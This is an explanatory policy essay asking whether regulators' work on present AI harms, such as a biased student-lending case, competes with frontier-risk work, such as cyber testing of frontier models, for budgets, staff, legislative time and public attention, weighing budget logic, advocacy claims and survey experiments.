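# Do present AI harms and frontier AI risks compete for regulators' money, staff and legislative time?

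## What are the two agendas, and what would show that they compete?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) because it already causes harm and because the most capable models, which people in the field call frontier models, might cause much worse harm. The *present-harm agenda* is public work against harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, fraud, privacy breaches and unsafe consumer products. The *frontier-risk agenda* is public work against severe harms from frontier models, which might help someone build a weapon, carry out a very large cyberattack, or act outside human control.

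Both agendas need public money, trained people and lawmakers' time. Some researchers and campaigners say that work on catastrophic risk diverts these from people AI is already harming, while others answer that the two agendas draw on different resources or help each other. Budgets, staffing tables and legislative calendars can help settle this dispute about cause and effect, but they are easy to misread.

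### A lender's model and a hacking test

A student loan case from July 2025 is typical of the present-harm agenda. The Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes how the lender, Earnest Operations, used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The office alleged that Earnest had never tested those models for disparate impact, the legal term for when a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group. One input was the average default rate among borrowers from a given college, which the office said was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop both practices and report regularly on its compliance.

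The Massachusetts attorney general had advised in April 2024 that existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law covers algorithmic decisions, so the state did not need a new AI statute for this case. An assistant attorney general, a division chief and a paralegal from the consumer protection division handled the case, with help from one investigator in another division.

The frontier-risk case is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for models to attack. The range tested whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself when nobody had planted one, according to the abstract of the technical report *Cyber Testing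 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with a security firm helping to build it and the national cyber agency reviewing the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do but little about what an ordinary user could get them to do.

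The distinction between actual and possible harm is useful, but it does not separate the two agendas. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which AI leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Yet part of the complaint against Earnest, the present-harm case, was that it had failed to guard against a risk, which is a possible harm. And if a model helped criminals shut down a hospital tomorrow, that would be an incident, but it would still belong to the frontier-risk agenda.

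Severity and the kind of model separate the two agendas more clearly. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies the term "catastrophic risk" only to frontier models, and only where there is a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Few lending cases will come near that threshold. But severity doesn't separate the agendas completely, because Perset and Aranda also allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

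### Who does the work

AISI tests what AI models can do and publishes its findings. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by autumn 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes that they did so voluntarily.

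Civil-rights and consumer agencies, such as the one in Massachusetts, enforce general laws whether or not a violation involves software. Sector regulators each oversee one industry. The US road-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and sets safety standards, and its remit includes self-driving cars. Legislatures write the rules that all these bodies apply. An *automated-decision bill* regulates AI that makes or shapes decisions about people's jobs, credit, housing, care or schooling. A *frontier-model bill* puts safety, reporting or audit duties on the developers of the most capable models.

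The places to look for competition are bodies that serve both agendas, such as legislatures and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task) and also coordinates enforcement of the EU AI Act as a whole. By contrast, the Massachusetts settlement and the British hacking test had different funders, staff and legal bases, so cancelling either one would not have helped the other.

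### What could run short

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety over "scarce resources", including attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that critics list the resources as talent, funding and attention. For public bodies, the four that matter most are money, specialist staff, legislative time and public attention, which run short in different ways.

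Agencies usually receive money in sums set aside for particular purposes. In the US federal government, Congress does this through an *appropriation*, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a fiscal year (October to September). A national legislature can increase the sum by taxing or borrowing more, so a shortage of money is partly the legislature's choice.

An agency can be short of staff even when it has enough money. Governments count staff in *full-time equivalents* (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year, but this count doesn't show what skills those people have. Zero Energy needed people who can attack and defend computer networks, while the Earnest case needed lawyers and an investigator, so the two teams were unlikely to have competed for the same recruits. But an agency that wanted to test a lender's model itself would need a statistician, and a testing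 institute might want to hire the same person.

Legislative time is the most rigid of the four because a session ends on a fixed date and committees can hear only so many bills before then. But lawmakers can address both present harms and frontier risks in one bill, so a crowded calendar need not force a choice between them.

Public attention has no obvious fixed total, and a news story about one danger of AI may make readers worry more or less about the others. Attention matters here mainly because ministers and legislators respond to it when they allocate money, staff and legislative time.

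An agenda can gain money, staff or legislative time while losing one of the others. For example, a consumer agency might keep its whole budget but lose its only two machine-learning engineers to a testing institute, and its accounts would not show that loss.

### Three tests

*Displacement* means that one agenda got less because the other got more. It could run in either direction. Three questions help to find it.

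A *shared pool* is one budget line, staff quota or legislative slot that must serve both agendas. The whole treasury is too broad a pool to be useful, because all public spending competes for it. It is more useful to ask who could have moved the resource from one agenda to the other. Two agencies with separate budget lines may still share a pool if one committee sets both under a single total.

One agenda can grow without taking anything from the other if the limit on their shared pool isn't binding, for example when posts stand vacant for lack of applicants or money goes back unspent. The limit usually does bind in American states, almost all of which must balance their budgets in some form, so a rise in one area typically means an equal cut elsewhere. In *The Political Economy of Budget Trade-offs*, Adolph, Breunig and Koski (2018) tracked these trades across eight categories of state spending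 from 1984 to 2009. National governments have more room because they can borrow, although every spending decision still has an opportunity cost.

Showing that the two agendas compete requires asking whether the losing one would otherwise have received the resource. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, requires a similar comparison. Officials must describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead, and always keep it on the shortlist as the benchmark for the other options. Here, the benchmark is a world in which frontier testing did not grow and everything else stayed the same. In that world, the money might have gone to consumer enforcement. But if it would have gone to defence or a tax cut, enforcement lost nothing to testing, even though the two shared a fixed pool.

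The answer to this question about the alternative decides whether the two agendas compete. The other two questions are easier to answer and help rule out direct competition, because without a shared pool and a binding limit it is hard to see how growth in one agenda could have directly taken resources from the other. Nobody observes the alternative, so one has to infer it from earlier spending plans, draft budgets, a bill's place in the queue, or what happened to similar bodies that had no frontier rival.

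### One set of figures, two histories

Suppose that a small country has a testing institute for frontier models, with a budget of 20 million, and a unit that enforces consumer law against companies using AI, with 40 million. A year later the institute has 30 million and the unit has 30 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

In one history, a single ministry pays for both bodies, and the finance minister has frozen its total at 60 million. The ministry had planned to keep the enforcement unit at 40 million, but it decides to expand testing, finds no other money, and takes 10 million from enforcement. This is displacement, because the unit would have kept its 40 million if testing had stayed at 20 million.

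In the other history, voters elect a government that wants lighter regulation and to lead the world in AI. It cuts the enforcement unit's budget by 10 million because it thinks enforcement burdens business. It gives the institute an extra 10 million from a defence fund because it considers testing a matter of national security. If someone had blocked the institute's increase, the money would have gone back to defence and the unit's budget would still have fallen to 30 million. The election is a *common cause*, meaning a third factor that explains what happened to both agendas.

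The accounts are identical, and the total is 60 million in each case. Only the unobserved column differs. The table also includes two histories in which both budgets rise.

| History | Testing institute | Enforcement unit | Enforcement if testing had stayed at 20 | Effect of testing's growth on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 20 → 30 | 40 → 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Common cause | 20 → 30 | 40 → 30 | 30 | 0 |
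| Complementary growth | 20 → 30 | 40 → 45 | 40 | +5 |
| Displacement behind a rise | 20 → 30 | 40 → 45 | 50 | −5 |

*Complementary growth* means that one agenda's resources grew partly because the other's did. For example, the institute's findings may have alarmed the legislature, which then voted more money for all kinds of AI oversight. But growth in both budgets does not prove this. Adolph and colleagues point out that when tax revenue grows unusually fast, the losers in a budget may lose only an increase they would otherwise have had, as in the last row.

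Shares can also mislead. In both of the lower rows, the enforcement unit's budget rises by 5 million while its share of the combined budget falls from 67% to 60%, so someone who saw only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the unit had lost money.

A real case can combine displacement with a common cause. Suppose the deregulating government would have cut enforcement from 40 million to 36 million anyway, and then took another 6 million to pay for testing. The common cause accounts for 4 million of the 10 million cut, and displacement accounts for the other 6 million. Such mixtures are plausible because Adolph and colleagues found that parties in control of American states paid for their own priorities by taking money from items their opponents preferred. One change of government can therefore both change which programs are favored and move money between them. They also found that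 budget rules and recessions shift money between categories.

Evidence beyond the two figures can distinguish the two histories. A memo transferring 10 million from one budget line to the other would point to displacement, and so would a draft budget from before the expansion with enforcement still at 40 million. A common cause would be much more likely if the enforcement cut came before the expansion, or if the same government also cut food inspection and workplace safety, which were not competing with a frontier institute for money.

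### Work that serves both

The examples so far assign each body to a single agenda, but much of the work belongs to both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* matches concerns that the two research communities share under different names. Ethics researchers ask for transparency and safety researchers ask for interpretability, but both want to understand how opaque systems work. Accountability and "scalable oversight" both concern how people can reliably supervise a complex system. A method that explains why a model gave its answer could help a lending regulator as well as a testing institute.

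The two fields still differ in emphasis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and found that ethics research focuses more on injustice and tangible harm, while safety research focuses more on anticipating risks from what AI can do. Both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Despite this overlap, they have little contact, and a language model that sorted the papers classified 95% of them as not engaging with the tensions between the fields. These findings describe researchers, and public agencies may divide their work differently.

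Labels such as "AI safety" are a poor guide to which agenda a piece of work serves. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers in AI safety and found that only 28 of them, 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk. Abstracts in the field tend to describe what a model does, such as producing a forbidden output, rather than whom it hurts, and none of the papers named Black communities. Research on harms to those communities in health care and hiring mostly appears under the heading of ethics, as work on bias. A budget line marked "AI safety" may therefore fund much work unrelated to catastrophe, and an analyst who counted all of it toward the frontier-risk agenda would overstate that agenda's funding.

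## Who says the agendas compete, and who denies it?

The current dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Critics responded that the letter distracted people from harms AI was already causing.

Critics have since used "distraction" to make several claims. Some mean that the press and public think less about discrimination when they hear about extinction. Others mean that money, staff or lawmakers' time goes to the wrong work. The claim about attention could be true even if the claims about resources are false, because a legislature can fund an enforcement agency that few voters think about.

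### The charge in 2023

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms "are real and present" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. As quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they agreed with some of FLI's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. They wanted people to discuss exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed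 campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The DAIR group mainly argued about what people discuss and what regulators should do next. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, made a firmer claim about law, saying that the letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." Showing this would require a case that an agency dropped, or a rule that lawmakers shelved, because officials had turned to long-term risk.

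The argument resumed in May, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about AI's dangers and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked people to "focus our attention on problems of today", a claim only about attention. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) disputes ranking extinction from AI as a global priority. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine and climate change were all urgent already. But if concern about extinction from AI takes attention from climate change or nuclear war, work against biased lending may lose nothing.

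In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and claimed that such talk hinders effective regulation of present harms. Price and Connelly (2023) quote the line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. Bender (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, similarly linked regulation to the study of "real harms". Supporting either claim would require identifying a particular law that would have passed, or passed sooner, if fewer people had talked about extinction.

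That July, Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Together, these arguments suggest a plausible sequence in which one danger captures public attention, officials follow the public, and they then direct money and legislation towards that danger. Any of these steps could fail, and survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi cast doubt on the first.

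The critics had firmer evidence about one event, the UK government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that they called the summit a "closed door event" that was too focused on remote risks. They contrasted those risks with being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of one's postcode. They wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

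Topics do compete for places on a summit's programme and guest list, though on a small scale, and three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic topics. So the signatories had a good case about attention at that summit, but they named no budget or bill. The organisers had said from the outset that they were not playing down bias or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national policy could handle better. The strength of that defence depends on the means those other channels had.

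The charge comes from within the industry as well as from its opponents. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Meta was developing frontier models, so it had an interest in steering regulators away from them.

### From general complaints to named institutions

By 2025 some critics were making more specific claims about policy. That June the AI Now Institute argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match people across most kinds of task, had gained "default priority" over other goals. It said talk of existential risk had also "narrowed the scope for policy intervention" by reducing the debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. It also complained that officials treat engineers as authorities on fields they barely know, while nurses and parents have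 to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI. This last complaint is about whom governments listen to, and it could be true even if regulators lost no staff.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) gives the fullest recent version of the claim that the agendas compete, arguing that "our attention and resources — and even our regulatory frameworks" are increasingly directed at the theoretical danger of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human thinking in every domain, while people suffer from actual dangers. O'Sullivan's legal examples are President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British taskforce that became AISI, and the EU AI Act.

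O'Sullivan's examples are not equally good evidence of competition. O'Sullivan accepts that the Biden order mentions civil rights, labour and discrimination, but points out that its most forceful duties fell on the developers of large models, who had to share technical information with the government. That difference doesn't show that the civil-rights provisions would have been stronger if Biden had left frontier models out, because a president can add provisions to an executive order without removing others. The EU Act, as O'Sullivan also says, does attempt to regulate present harms. The British taskforce is the better example because it had staff and spent public money. But O'Sullivan gives no budget figures, and the claim would fail if the money came from a source that would never have funded consumer or equality regulators.

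O'Sullivan also makes a claim about staff. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, has funded AI safety research and encouraged its supporters to take government jobs. O'Sullivan says that young researchers choose to work on superintelligence rather than present harms because it offers more money and prestige. But if they would otherwise have joined an AI company or studied physics, their choice didn't take any staff from regulators.

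*Testimony* (2026), a written submission to a New York State Senate hearing that January, is one of the few critiques that name a bill. It objects that recent state legislation covers only AI systems with a compute cost above $100 million, and only disasters that kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. It backs SB1169A, a state bill that ties risk to consequential decisions about people, whatever the size of the model. It also accepts that lawmakers must regulate "crisis scenarios", so it is asking for a second law alongside the frontier law. The frontier law would have displaced SB1169A only if work on it had left lawmakers too little time to pass the bill.

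In September 2026 the argument returned nearly unchanged. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within weeks, Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) had restated, in general terms, the case for attending to present harms. The charge tends to come back when a warning about catastrophe makes the news, which is a reason to suspect that it has more to do with publicity than with budgets.

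### Why others see no contest, or a shared cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, thinks one should usually assume that claims that one AI danger distracts from another are false. He argues that telling people about a new way in which AI is frightening rarely makes them less afraid of the old ways, and may well make them more afraid. He also thinks policies against catastrophe mostly help with everyday harms or leave them unaffected, and that the reverse is mostly true.

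Mowshowitz does make exceptions. He accepts that politicians can focus on only so much, that opponents may pick out the weakest of several arguments and ignore the rest, and that anyone dividing a limited pool of money has to choose. He also accepts that some quick remedies for today's systems will fail on stronger ones. These exceptions matter here because he would expect a trade-off over a fixed budget line or in a short legislative session, and his argument is weakest on money, though strongest on attention.

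Some researchers go further and say that work on one agenda advances the other. Writing as AI safety researchers, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The civil-society groups that criticised the British summit similarly wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Neither statement gives a regulator much reason to pay for dangerous-capability tests, since both are about how work on present harms helps with future ones. Work on future risks would also have to help with present harms, for instance if a testing institute's methods let an enforcement agency examine a hiring tool.

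Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He no longer believes that such a distraction affects either individual opinion or the coalitions that lobby for policy. He says the AI ethics and AI safety camps have benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

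Narayanan and O'Sullivan read the same executive order in opposite ways. Narayanan's reading fits its contents better, since the order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as frontier models. But an order can easily include something for every side. Carrying it out is a harder test of his view, because agencies have to find the staff and money. A memo moving staff from one half of the order to the other would count heavily against him.

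There has also been some open cooperation. In spring 2026 a group of 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation, citing discrimination and threats to workers' rights. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that FLI, whose pause letter had set off the argument three years earlier, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing a letter takes little effort, so this is modest evidence, but it would be odd for FLI to sign if it thought worker protection was competing with its own cause.

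### The case that industry is the real opponent

Myers West's emphasis has shifted since 2023. After the US Senate's leaders had held nine "insight forums" on AI and published a list of proposals, Kak and Myers West, who lead AI Now together, called the forums "a stalling tactic". They said the momentum to regulate had gone into a closed process that industry dominated, while time to pass anything was running out. On this account, companies delayed both agendas, and neither took legislative time from the other. The account would be wrong if no AI bill had enough votes to pass anyway, because the forums would then have delayed nothing.

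In June 2026, Myers West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that a few companies' control over AI was shifting the risks onto the public. She also described "crowding out", but of private investment rather than regulators' budgets. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and she warned that this could leave manufacturers with less capital.

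*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) links this complaint to the older one. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, because each new warning persuades investors that the technology must be extraordinary. The AI Now Institute made much the same point in 2025. This claim is testable in principle. If investment rises just as fast after an impressive new model as after a frightening interview, the warnings probably add little to it.

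State lawmakers have their own reasons to see industry and its allies in Washington as the main obstacle. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, legislators from Minnesota, Vermont and elsewhere listed deepfakes, exploited workers and threats to critical infrastructure together as reasons to leave states free to regulate. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption*, a coalition letter of June 2026, calls the states "the only enforcers in the country" protecting the public from AI harms and names the federal bill it opposes.

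Some of the politicians most worried about catastrophe also blame the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the argument for the bill, that Congress must not "let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules."

All of these people are proposing a common cause, in the sense used earlier. If they are right, both agendas will do badly where companies and deregulating politicians are strong, and cutting frontier testing would not bring enforcement money back. A clear counterexample would be an agency whose leaders wanted more regulation but still cut its discrimination work to pay for frontier testing. A bargain in Congress that offered rules on frontier models in return for blocking state laws would be harder to classify,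 because it would involve both industry pressure and displacement.

### The complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction think that attention to present harms has damaged their own work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, has complained that smaller, present-day issues derailed work on keeping AI from killing everyone. Mowshowitz agrees in part, though he thinks worries about AI usually reinforce each other. He argues that AI ethics has "poisoned the well", so that people in the Trump administration and many in Congress now recoil from the word "safety" because they associate it with ethics campaigns. He says they will often engage with extinction risk once someone can explain it, but that the association makes it hard to get a hearing. His central example of this damage is the Biden order, which Narayanan offers as an example of mutual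 benefit.

This is a claim about political goodwill. On this view, a broad law against present harms could hurt frontier safety without reducing its funding, because lawmakers who had fought over a sweeping discrimination bill might have no patience left for a narrow one on weapons or cyberattacks.

Others also say that people who see bias or misinformation as the real problem draw funding and researchers away from alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that halting the development of more powerful AI would give people time to deal with present harms, whereas a fair lending model does nothing to stop a hostile superintelligence. This second argument is about which problem to solve first, and it could be right even if neither side had ever lost a researcher to the other.

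The evidence for the reverse complaint is thin, partly because researchers have mostly tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about bias. Finding that it does not leaves open whether talk of bias reduces concern about extinction. The US testing centre dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, which fits Mowshowitz's account of the word. But it fits equally well with a government that dislikes all regulation and would have resisted rules on frontier models even if nobody had campaigned about bias. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how the same legislators treated narrow frontier-model bills and broad packages. If the narrow bills did no better, present-harm rules were probably not the obstacle to regulating frontier models.

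## Does attention to catastrophic risk reduce concern about present harms?

People who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms assume that attention is limited. Research on news and politics supports that assumption, but it gives much less support to the further claim that a new worry about AI must weaken an older one.

### Why attention might run out

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) describes social problems as competing for scarce public attention. Each public arena, such as the news media, has a finite "carrying capacity". *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) reports that an American network's evening news ran for about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Hilgartner and Bosk also argue that people deal first with problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus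 compassion" left for anything else.

So a week of front-page stories about extinction will push other stories off the front page, though not necessarily stories about biased lending.

Zhu tested a strict version of the theory, in which attention is zero-sum and one issue can rise only if another falls. The test covered 48 weeks from June 1990, when Americans were worried about the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and a recession. Zhu counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared them with polls that asked for the most important problem facing the country. For two issues, the model is:

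ΔP = bMQ − cNP

P and Q are the shares of people who named the first and second issues in the previous week, and M and N are the amounts of news about those issues in that week. bMQ is the share of people who switch from the second issue to the first because of news about the first, and cNP is the share who switch the other way because of news about the second. ΔP is the resulting change in P. If attention is zero-sum, b and c should both be positive.

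The deficit and the war fitted the model. War news drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit news drew it away from the war around the federal government's shutdown that October. The recession did not fit the model, since news about the deficit or the war made people more worried about it, probably because reporters kept speculating about damage to the economy. Zhu also cites research which found that coverage of AIDS, cancer or sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on the other two issues or reinforced them.

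AI's dangers may well behave like the war and the recession. An article about models escaping human control can easily mention job losses or deepfakes, which would fit Mowshowitz's view that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Zhu's evidence has weaknesses, though, because the three issues made up only about 40% of poll answers and group totals cannot show that particular people changed their minds. Asking people to name the most important problem also builds in some competition, since one answer's share can rise only if others fall.

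### Three experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, only about existential threats. A second group read only about immediate dangers and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

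In February 2024, Study 1 asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI is of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May, Study 2 asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood (within ten years) and impact separately. In June, Study 3 asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact. Nobody took part in more than one study.

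The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The figure in brackets is an adjusted P value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
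|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
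| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, but only one of those six is significant. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

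The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It is the paper's best evidence for distraction, and it has a plausible explanation. A biased hiring tool may seem like a smaller problem when compared with the end of humanity, even to someone who thinks it just as likely as before. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. That study was larger, and each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Chance is therefore the more likely explanation, but Study 3 had no British participants, so it did not retest the British half of Study 2.

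These experiments are good evidence against a crude version of the distraction claim, in which a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about discrimination, but weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such headlines. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between risks, since someone who gives extinction nine out of ten can give job losses nine as well. Hoes put the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

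### When people have to choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. The survey tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The researchers used the answers to work out how strong each message was relative to the others.

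Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI, and all four want policies that reduce catastrophic risk. So they had no obvious reason to want the existential messages to fail. They mostly acknowledge their test's limits. Three messages cannot represent a whole theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. The test also measured what people said would move them to act, rather than whether they acted.

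Because the format makes the themes compete, the test cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone care less about jobs. It does suggest that extinction would compete only weakly for public attention. The result is less comforting for campaigners against discrimination, because inequality, the theme closest to their concerns, was also among the weaker ones. If bias in lending does lose public attention to another AI story, that story may well be about job losses or children's safety.

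Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that worry about everyday harms could help the frontier-risk agenda. For instance, a public outcry over chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which could also apply to catastrophic risks. They accept that the outcry might equally lead only to age limits on chatbots.

### What happened after spring 2023

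Surveys and experiments can miss the effects of a warning that dominates the news for weeks. The first wave of extinction stories, in spring 2023, offers some evidence on those effects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites Grunewald, who in late 2023 collected five kinds of evidence on whether the wave had hurt work on present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance, closer to the people worried about catastrophe than to their critics, and described each kind as weak on its own.

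Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after the wave began. Interest in almost everything related to AI was rising then, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. Interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations in the model. It was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. These estimates hold only if no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald thought unlikely. Copyright is also a poor indicator, since people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

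During the wave of talk about extinction from AI, several of its critics, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster. The public may have become more interested in present harms, or the dispute may have drawn attention to both sides.

The money for work on present harms came from charities. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the surge in attention to catastrophic risk. Foundation grants are also weak evidence of how much money a legislature will give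 a civil-rights agency.

On policy, Grunewald relied mainly on President Biden's executive order, which addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, though introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one. Grunewald counted the British summit as some evidence that attention to catastrophic risk does reduce concern about present harms.

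The fifth kind of evidence was an analogy with the environment. Concern about climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning up their air. But, as Grunewald conceded, air pollution could have fallen even if climate change had distracted people from it.

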